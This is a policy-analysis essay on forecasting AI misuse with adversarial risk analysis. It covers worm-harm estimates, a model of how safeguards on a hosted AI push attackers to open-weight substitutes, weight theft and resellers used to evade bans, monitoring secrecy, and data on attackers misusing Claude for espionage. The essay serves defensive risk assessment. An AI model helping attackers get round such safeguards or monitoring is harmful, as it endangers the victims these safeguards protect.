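Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) come closer to ARA because they estimate separately what attackers can do and what they would be willing to do. They study worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. They estimate that of two worms that damaged data in 2017, WannaCry cost the world roughly $1 billion and NotPetya roughly $10 billion.

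The hardest part of building such a worm is developing what they call an elite exploit, code that takes control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. They estimate the extra harm if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one with three months of full-time work. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply capability by willingness to get the chance of an attack in a year. They combine these chances, treating the classes as independent, to get the chance of at least one attack, and multiply that by the damage from a worm. They estimate that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in harm a year, with wide uncertainty.

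Willingness here means the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release a worm during the year if able to. Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and also surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. Only four experts and 13 forecasters answered this part of the survey. The last row of the table is a new calculation from their figures. It assumes that AI makes every attacker capable, and that safeguards then stop all individual hackers and no other attackers.

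| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| Chance of an attack if safeguards stop only individuals | 11% | 89% | 92% |

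Without safeguards, the chance of an attack would be above 99% in every column. Safeguards against individuals could therefore nearly solve the problem or barely affect it, depending mostly on what criminal gangs and states want, which more testing of the AI model wouldn't show.

Halstead and Righetti have a decent argument for their low figure for gangs. A worm that spreads everywhere attracts police attention and may hit the country that shelters the gang. The Conficker worm of 2008 spread so widely that the criminals behind it found it too risky to use. But the argument is weaker for terrorists, who are in the same class. Halstead and Righetti also say they have low confidence in the estimate.

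The model still takes the attacker's willingness to use a worm as an input, which is held fixed when AI makes worms easier to build. An ARA would derive it by comparing a worm with the attacker's other options. North Korea, for example, seems to have released WannaCry for money, but the worm's payment addresses received only about $250,000. Its targeted theft from Bangladesh's central bank took $81 million. If AI made both kinds of attack easier, a government that wanted money would probably choose more thefts. The risk from worms could then stay low while the total harm from hacking rose.

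In the survey, the median expert and the median forecaster both thought a closed model with safeguards would make a $10 billion worm attack less likely than an open-weight release would. They also expected a four-month head start for defenders to help. Individual answers varied widely. Respondents thought safeguards would mostly affect less skilled attackers, and many worried that sophisticated ones would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service.

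However, the survey's respondents had to assume that no open-weight model was meaningfully better than the best one available in August 2024. Their answers therefore show what safeguards might achieve if attackers had no good substitute. Elsewhere in the same report, Halstead and Righetti put open models about six months behind the leading ones and say attackers can easily switch to them.

### A safeguard and a substitute

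An invented example shows how much a substitute can matter. Suppose the value of misuse to different attackers is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Using a hosted model costs each of them 1, in the same units. They could also use an open-weight model, which costs 1 as well but gives them only 0.6 of the value. An attacker who values misuse at *v* compares three options:

Hosted model: v − 1

Open-weight model: 0.6v − 1

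Neither: 0

At these costs, the hosted model is always better for an attacker than the open one, so the 90% of attackers with *v* above 1 misuse it. The developer then adds a safeguard that raises the cost of the hosted model to 4. An attacker now prefers the hosted model only if *v* − 4 is more than 0.6*v* − 1, that is, when *v* is above 7.5, so 25% of attackers still use it. The 58% with *v* between about 1.7 and 7.5 use the open model, and the other 17% do nothing.

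Suppose each misuse of the hosted model does 1 unit of harm and each misuse of the open model does 0.6. Average harm per attacker falls from 0.90 to 0.25 + 0.58 × 0.6 = 0.60. Total harm falls by a third, although the developer sees misuse of its own model fall by 72%.

| Cost of using the hosted model | Use the hosted model | Use the open model | Total harm | Fall the developer sees | Fall in total harm |
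|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 2 | 75% | 8% | 0.80 | 17% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% | 0.70 | 44% | 22% |
| 4 | 25% | 58% | 0.60 | 72% | 33% |
| 5 or more | 0 | 83% | 0.50 | 100% | 44% |

If 1 unit of average harm equals $100 million a year, raising the cost from 1 to 4 saves the public $30 million. A developer that looked only at its own service would estimate the saving at $65 million. It would be right about its own legal and reputational risk, but it could spend $50 million to prevent $30 million of harm.

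The open model also limits how much harm safeguards can prevent. Once the hosted model costs 5 to misuse, nobody misuses it, and stricter safeguards would only inconvenience honest customers. Without the open model, harm would keep falling until it reached zero at a cost of 10.

Below that limit, total harm is the same with or without the open model. At a cost of 4 and with no open model, 60% of attackers would misuse the hosted one, and harm would again be 0.60. When the open model is available, some of these attackers switch to it and do less damage, while others who would have given up use it. The two effects cancel out exactly, because the example assumes that values are evenly spread and that the open model is less useful to attackers and less harmful to others by the same proportion.

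The result depends heavily on the second of those assumptions. If misuse of the open model did as much harm as misuse of the hosted one, the safeguard would cut total harm only from 0.90 to 0.83. If misuse of the open model did over 11% more harm than misuse of the hosted one, the safeguard would increase total harm. That could happen if the developer had been catching some attackers and warning their victims, which it can't do when attackers run a model on their own machines.

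The safeguard also loses value as open models improve. If an open model were 90% as good as the hosted one and its misuse did 90% as much harm, raising the cost to 4 would drive every attacker away from the hosted model but reduce total harm by only 0.10. A developer should therefore review its safeguards when somebody else releases a strong open model, as well as when it releases one of its own.

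Whether to tell attackers about a safeguard also depends on the substitute. Suppose the developer installs monitoring that stops 70% of hosted misuse before it does harm, instead of raising the cost. The table shows total harm.

| | Attackers don't know about the monitoring | Attackers know |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Open model available | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The developer should announce its monitoring if attackers have no open model to switch to, because some of them will give up. If they do have one, the developer should keep the monitoring secret, because announcing it would send every attacker to the open model. The secret probably won't last, since attackers will notice when their plans keep failing, but even a few months of secrecy could be useful.

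Spending money on protecting victims avoids much of this problem. If the hosted model had no safeguards but better security halved every attack's chance of success, whichever model the attacker used, 80% of attackers would still try, but total harm would fall to 0.40. Safeguards that work by making the hosted model harder or more expensive to use cannot reduce total harm below 0.50.

### Evidence about attackers' choices in 2026

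The example assumes that attackers compare models and switch when one becomes too burdensome to use. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic provide some of the best data on real misuse. They analysed 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing cases with enough detail to classify. Attackers mostly used Claude to prepare for attacks. They used 560 of the accounts to develop malware, for instance, but only 54 to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

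These attackers chose a hosted model with safeguards even though open models were available. Some were highly capable. One, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a Chinese state-sponsored group, had Claude carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. This fits the example, in which the attackers with the most to gain stay with the better model. However, open models were further behind then than in the summer of 2026, so the same attackers might choose differently now.

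Anthropic also gave each account a risk score, based on who the attacker was, how much Claude contributed and how much harm the misuse caused or could have caused. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

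Displacement could produce the same pattern. In the example, raising the cost of the hosted model from 1 to 3 increases the share of its misusers with a value above 7.5 from 28% to 50%, because the less committed attackers leave, even though no attacker has become more dangerous. There is no direct evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but the data can't rule it out, because attackers disappear from its records whether they give up or switch to an open model.

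The data also can't show how many attackers a safeguard deters, because it covers only some of the people Anthropic caught. An analyst shouldn't put the risk scores into SaferAI's formula either. Guru and colleagues designed them to show which cases deserve attention, not to predict whether an attack will succeed.

Evidence that attackers are using open models would be easy to misread. Suppose attacks that relied on such models rose sharply after a developer tightened its safeguards. If the attackers had switched from the developer's hosted model, its safeguards would be achieving less than its own records suggest. But the attackers might instead be new to hacking and drawn in by a cheap model that had just come out, and the safeguards may then be working as well as the developer thinks.

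Resold access weakens safeguards in a different way, because the reseller deals with the identity checks and bans and spreads the cost across customers. Suppose a reseller in the example offers the hosted model at a cost of 2 after the developer has raised the direct cost to 4. Then 75% of attackers would buy from the reseller, and total harm would be 0.80 instead of 0.60, so the safeguard would lose two-thirds of its benefit. A developer in this position might reduce harm more by detecting resellers than by making its refusals stricter.

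Counts of software flaws could offer a rougher check on how attackers choose. Suppose AI doubled the number of flaws recorded in a year from 50,000 to 100,000. If attackers exploited 1% of flaws both before and after the increase, the number exploited would double from 500 to 1,000. If they could handle only 500 flaws a year, the share exploited would fall to 0.5%. In either case, a risk model that counted every new flaw as a new attack would be far too pessimistic, because most flaws would never lead to an attack.

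The percentage would reveal little about why attackers ignored the other flaws. They might have lacked the skill, had easier ways in, or expected no profit from using them. A flaw that attackers used once would count the same as one they used against 10,000 companies, and attacks that nobody detected wouldn't count at all. The percentage also wouldn't distinguish attackers who used AI from those who didn't, so it couldn't show whether any AI developer's safeguards made a difference.

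To measure switching, a developer would have to follow attackers after it blocks them. Anthropic already shares technical details of attackers' methods with government and industry partners. If it tightened a safeguard on a known date, other providers could check whether the same tools and methods turned up in their own records over the next few weeks. Those providers wouldn't see attackers who ran open models on their own computers. The best evidence about these attackers would probably come from people who investigate break-ins, if they routinely recorded which model the attacker had used.

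## How good are the forecasts, and do they improve decisions?

An attack forecast in adversarial risk analysis (ARA) rests on someone's judgements about what attackers want, believe and can do. Running the simulation more times won't correct bad judgements. There is some evidence about how good these judgements are. There is also some evidence that ARA improves decisions, but nearly all of it comes from attackers that the researchers themselves simulated.

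### What the analyst has to estimate

Suppose a developer has three possible defences, and an attacker can try one of three attacks or stay away. Each attack can succeed or fail. If the attacker can see the defence, the analyst has to judge nine probabilities, which are how likely the attacker thinks each attack is to succeed against each defence. The analyst also has to judge how much the attacker values each of seven outcomes, which are the success or failure of each attack and no attack at all.

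A model usually needs more quantities when the attacker sees less of the defence. Rios Insua and colleagues set out separate models for attackers who see all of the defence, part of it or none of it. This table counts the quantities each model would need in the example, assuming the hidden part of a partly visible defence has two versions, such as strong or weak monitoring.

| What the attacker sees | What the analyst has to judge | Quantities |
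|---|---|---|
| The whole defence | His values and his estimates of success | 16 |
| Part of it | The same for each hidden version, plus what he infers about the hidden part | 28 |
| Nothing | His values, his estimates of success, and a direct judgement of which defence he expects | 18 |
| Nothing | The same, but with his expectation worked out from how he sees her decision | 34 |
| Nothing | The same, with one more step of reasoning | 49 |

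She is unsure about all of these, so each needs a range, which takes at least two numbers.

An expert asked directly for the chance of each attack under each defence would need to give only nine numbers. ARA is more work for a problem this small, but it saves work when there are many combinations of defences, as in the bioterrorism example.

Analysts can also shorten the list by treating some of the numbers as known. In *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) use eleven ranges to describe a hacker, one for his chance of success at each of ten levels of protection and one for his appetite for risk. They assume exact values for everything else about him, including the €2 million he would gain from a successful attack. This makes the analysis manageable, but the forecast leaves out any uncertainty about that gain.

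### Is it better to ask for the parts?

Supporters of ARA argue that an expert can judge an attacker's aims and beliefs more easily than the probability of an attack. Merrick and Parnell (2011) reached this view in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* after applying event trees, Bayesian networks, game theory and several other methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. They concluded that forecasting attackers' decisions directly is complex, especially because attackers adapt to defences. ARA and a related method of Parnell's help to break the task into smaller judgements.

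The examples were illustrative and included no real attacks to score the forecasts against. The comparison shows the assumptions behind each method and how far the results differ, but it can't show which method forecasts best.

Breaking a judgement into parts doesn't automatically make it more accurate. Suppose an analyst multiplies three estimates to get the chance of an attack, and each is typically off by 20%. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by about 35%. If she overestimates all three by 20%, the product is 73% too high. An expert whose direct guesses are typically off by 50% would do better with the three-part method only if her estimate of each part were typically off by less than about 29%, again assuming independent errors.

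The two approaches can disagree, as they did in the insider example by Joshi and colleagues. The simulated figures came from some odd assumptions about what insiders want, and nobody would have noticed those assumptions if the organisation had asked only for the final numbers. An organisation can use both approaches and investigate any gap between the figures. *Outthinking the Terrorists* reviews direct questioning of intelligence experts alongside models of attackers' decisions, and adds a third source, text mining of intelligence data.

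### Describing attackers in advance

Developers often test what a model would let an attacker do without describing the attacker clearly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the safety policies of 12 AI developers. One company, Magic, specified a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months to spare and $1 million of computing power. Others used labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them, and some didn't describe attackers at all.

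Zhang proposes that developers choose a profile from six attributes before they start testing.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing tools | Expands what AI models can do | 5 |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field | 5 |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people | 5 |
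| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities, sustained over time | 4 |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 5 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 5 |

The tiers allow 12,500 profiles, including attackers who don't fit a single scale from weak to strong, such as a small extremist cell with little money but a lot of expertise and patience. Writing the profile down first also makes it harder to dismiss a worrying result later by calling the attacker unrealistic.

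An analyst could use these profiles as the starting point for the simulated attackers in an ARA, to help her decide which attacks each one could afford and how likely he would be to succeed. But the tiers are wide, so the share of attackers who can afford an attack depends on how budgets are distributed within a tier. Suppose an attack costs $30,000 and the tier runs from $1,000 to $50,000. If budgets are spread evenly across that range, 41% of attackers in the tier can afford it. If small budgets are more common, so that a budget is as likely to fall between $1,000 and $2,000 as between $2,000 and $4,000, and so on for each doubling, only 13% can.

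She would also need to know which profiles are common. She can't work this out one attribute at a time, because the attributes tend to be correlated. For example, few institutions with 100 members have less than $1,000.

The larger gap is that all six attributes describe what an attacker can do, so the analyst would have to get the attacker's aims and beliefs about the defence from another source. Two attackers with identical profiles might react to a new safeguard in opposite ways if one wants a ransom and the other wants revenge.

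### How accurate are judgements about AI misuse?

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which are scarce for serious attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, treats validation as one of the field's open problems.

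Forecasts of bioweapon risk could take more than a decade to check. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median was 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A decade without such an epidemic would hardly help anyone choose between these figures, because it would be likely under either, with a probability of 97% at 0.3% a year and 86% at 1.5%.

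Researchers therefore often report whether experts agree. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, though all were very uncertain. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had made their forecasts without seeing the report, since its numbers may have influenced theirs.

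Trials can measure some of the inputs. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. These forecasts can be scored against the trial's results, and they are relevant to estimating an attacker's chance of success. Trials can't measure what makes people want to start an epidemic in the same way, because they can't randomly assign that intent.

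People can also disagree enormously about an adversary's willingness, as they did about criminal gangs in Halstead and Righetti's worm study. An ARA has to explain that willingness, so it can't avoid the disagreement, but it could show whether people disagree about the gangs' aims or about how the gangs would pursue them.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes replacing people with language models in the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. This would make judgements much cheaper to collect. A three-round study with people usually takes three or four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. With simulated experts, an analyst could repeat the study whenever new evidence arrived.

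It would be hard to tell whether simulated experts' estimates were right. Murray and colleagues had a cybersecurity expert check theirs for implausible estimates, but a plausible estimate can still be wrong. Simulated experts may also share a mistake. The average of five people's estimates is typically off by only about 9 percentage points if they make independent errors of about 20 points, but if a single language model plays all five and is 20 points too high each time, the average is also 20 points too high.

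Misuse of hosted models would be a better test of forecasts because it happens often. For example, a developer could forecast how many banned customers will try to return within a month, then compare the forecast with what happened. Within a year, it would learn something about how well its analysts forecast, though predicting lone users well wouldn't prove that they could predict a government.

### Learning from incidents

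Analysts can also update their forecasts when attacks happen. Wang and Neil extend their ARA model to cover this, whether the defender sees the attacks or only their consequences.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is running a sustained campaign to break into its network. If so, the state has an 80% chance of getting in each year, and the developer would detect half of those intrusions, so it has a 40% chance of seeing one. If there is no campaign, there is still a 5% chance of seeing something that looks like one. Then the security team finds an intrusion. The chance that there is a campaign becomes:

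(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 = 77%

If the team finds nothing all year, the chance falls to 21%. But that figure depends on how many intrusions the team misses, which it can't learn from its own records.

| Share of the state's intrusions that the analyst thinks the team detects | Chance of a campaign after one quiet year | After three quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 0.4% |
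| 50% | 21% | 10% |
| 10% | 29% | 28% |

An analyst who assumes her company would notice every theft will be almost certain, after three years without detecting one, that no state is interested in stealing its models. If the company detects only one intrusion in ten, those years should barely change her estimate.

Missed intrusions also distort her picture of who attacks. Suppose criminals and states each break in ten times, and the team catches 60% of the criminals' intrusions but only 10% of the states'. It will see six criminal intrusions and one by a state, so states will appear to be responsible for 14% of intrusions when they are responsible for half. If better monitoring then doubles the share of state intrusions the team catches, state attacks will seem to have doubled.

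The developer can get a rough detection rate by hiring testers to break in and counting how often its staff notice. This rate probably overstates the share of state intrusions the staff would catch, since few testers are as good as a top intelligence agency. The analyst should therefore try several lower rates.

### Tests against simulated attackers

The convoy simulation by Banks and colleagues is the most systematic test of whether allowing for an opponent improves decisions. They varied four things: how the commander searched for routes, which type of insurgent she faced (if any), whether her estimates of rewards and costs were accurate or 10% too high or low, and whether she allowed for an insurgent. They ran each of the 54 combinations on the same 100 networks, for a total of 5,400 journeys.

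Allowing for an insurgent raised her score by about 5 points when he was there and lowered it by nearly as much when he wasn't, so she should allow for one if she thinks the chance of an insurgent is above roughly 50%. Scores also varied by about 11 points for reasons outside the four factors. The type of insurgent, or his absence, explained about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with less than 1% for whether she allowed for him.

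When an insurgent was present, a 10% error in the defender's estimates of rewards and costs made almost no difference. That is mildly reassuring. Being wrong about the insurgent could matter much more, but the simulation couldn't test this because he was always one of the two types she considered. A harder test would include an insurgent who chose junctions at random or had studied her earlier routes.

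Rios Insua and colleagues describe a test that used real emails but simulated spammers. The spammers tried to get past a filter by adding a word common in legitimate email to each spam message.

| Filter | Emails | Classified correctly | Spam missed | Honest mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 88.6% | 19% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary | Altered by spammers | 76.1% | 50% | 6.8% |
| ARA | Altered by spammers | 91.9% | 17.7% | 1.9% |

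(The paper gives 68% for the honest mail that the ordinary filter blocked. That must be a misprint for 6.8%, because a filter that blocked so much honest mail and missed 19% of spam couldn't be right more than 81% of the time.)

The ARA filter did very well, partly because the simulated spammers behaved as it assumed they would, altering spam and leaving legitimate mail alone. The filter it was compared with didn't account for attackers, so the test shows that accounting for spammers helps, but not that ARA is the best way to do it.

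The ARA filter did better on altered emails than the ordinary filter did on unaltered ones, which is also odd, because forecasting the spammers well should at best have undone the damage they caused. The researchers point to earlier findings that allowing for an opponent can make a classifier more accurate in general, so part of the improvement may have little to do with predicting the spammers' choices.

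Ekin and colleagues tested how well ARA and a simple game-theoretic solution perform when the attacker isn't quite as expected. In their example, a firm picks a level of protection from 0 to 9, and a hacker who sees the level decides whether to attack. Each level costs €50,000 more than the one below, and a successful attack costs the firm €7 million. The game-theoretic solution relies on a single best guess about the hacker and picks level 8, which is just enough to deter him if that guess is right.

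The researchers then varied the hacker's appetite for risk and his estimates of success 10,000 times. Level 8 was the best choice in only 25% of cases, while level 9 was best in 42%. ARA, which accounts for the uncertainty from the start, recommended level 9, and still did after the researchers made the hacker's beliefs much more uncertain.

Level 8 went wrong because, under the paper's formulas, it deters only hackers whose appetite for risk is below about 1.15 on the paper's scale. The paper's best guess was 1, but it treated all values from 0 to 2 as equally likely, so about 42% of possible hackers would attack.

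The comparison was generous to ARA, though. The researchers drew the hacker's appetite for risk from the same range that ARA had assumed. They also tested level 8 against thousands of individual hackers, but tested ARA's recommendation by changing the overall uncertainty only once. Level 9 wasn't the best choice against most individual hackers either.

Level 9 was also a strong choice at that price. By the paper's figures, it is better than level 8 if the chance of an attack on level 8 is above 23%, even if level 9 deters nobody. A game theorist who considered the full range of hackers would have chosen it too. The example is a good argument against relying on one best guess, and ARA is one of several ways to avoid that.

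The Spanish document-management firm's original options jumped from 10 to 1,000 Gbps of protection. In the same paper, Ekin and colleagues let it choose in steps of 5 Gbps, and 15 Gbps was enough to deter the simulated competitor. A better forecast would not have revealed this if the firm had kept its original options.

### Deployed security games

Stackelberg security games have a stronger record because people have used them. The developers of PROTECT, which began scheduling US Coast Guard patrols in Boston in 2011, compared its schedules with earlier handmade ones. They also had a team of mock attackers assess the patrols, and the team judged them a stronger deterrent after PROTECT was introduced. Anti-poaching researchers have gone further, sending rangers to areas that a model rated as high or low risk and counting the snares they found.

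Even these evaluations leave out a lot. Mock attackers may not behave like terrorists, and a port that had no attacks before the new patrols can't have fewer after them. Counting snares tests whether a model can predict where poachers go, which is only part of deciding where to send patrols.

ARA does not seem to have a comparable record. None of the tests above put a real defender using ARA against a real attacker, and the business case from Spain ends with a recommendation. A government or company may have tried the method and kept the results secret.

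The deployed games provide some indirect support for ARA, because ARA and a Bayesian Stackelberg game can agree when the attacker sees the defence. If such a game works well at an airport, forecasting the attacker's best response and planning around it is a sound approach there. That result would not show whether ARA's procedure for forming beliefs about the attacker is better than a security officer's guess.

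### Does ARA give guesses false precision?

Running a guess through a simulation can make it look like a measurement. A forecast of 42% may come from 10,000 draws, but if the analyst invented the input ranges, the second digit means very little. She can partly answer this objection by finding out how accurate the forecast has to be.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million. It would prevent $30 million of harm if attackers gave up, and none if they switched to another model. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that they would give up, so the safeguard would prevent $12 million of harm on average and is worth buying. The same decision holds for any chance above about 33%, so two analysts who put the chance at 40% and 70% can agree to buy the safeguard without settling on an exact figure.

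This is sensitivity analysis, and it works badly if the analyst changes only one number at a time. The safeguard is still worth buying if the chance is 35% or if it would prevent only $26 million of harm, but not if both are true, because it then prevents $9.1 million on average. Ekin and colleagues avoid this problem by repeatedly drawing all the uncertain numbers together and recording how much worse the recommended choice is than the best one. If the difference is ever larger than the defender can accept, they advise gathering more data or switching to a more cautious rule.

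The developer can't use sensitivity analysis to find out whether the true chance is above 33%, or to discover an attack that the analyst left out. In the earlier example, adding the thief's option to copy the model instead of stealing it quadrupled the loss needed to justify the strongest security. Varying the numbers in the original analysis wouldn't have revealed this.

If the decision is close, the analyst can work out how much it is worth spending to learn more. With perfect knowledge of how attackers would react, the developer would buy the safeguard only if it would work, and would gain $8 million on average instead of $2 million, so that knowledge is worth $6 million. A study that was right 80% of the time would be worth $3.2 million, and one that was right 60% of the time would be worth $0.4 million. One that was right 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because the developer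 would buy the safeguard whatever the result.

These calculations can stop a company from paying for research that won't affect its decision. But they rely on the same beliefs as the forecast. If the analyst had started out 90% sure that attackers would give up, she would have calculated that even the 80% accurate study was worthless. So an analyst who is wrongly confident about attackers will also conclude that she doesn't need to learn more about them.
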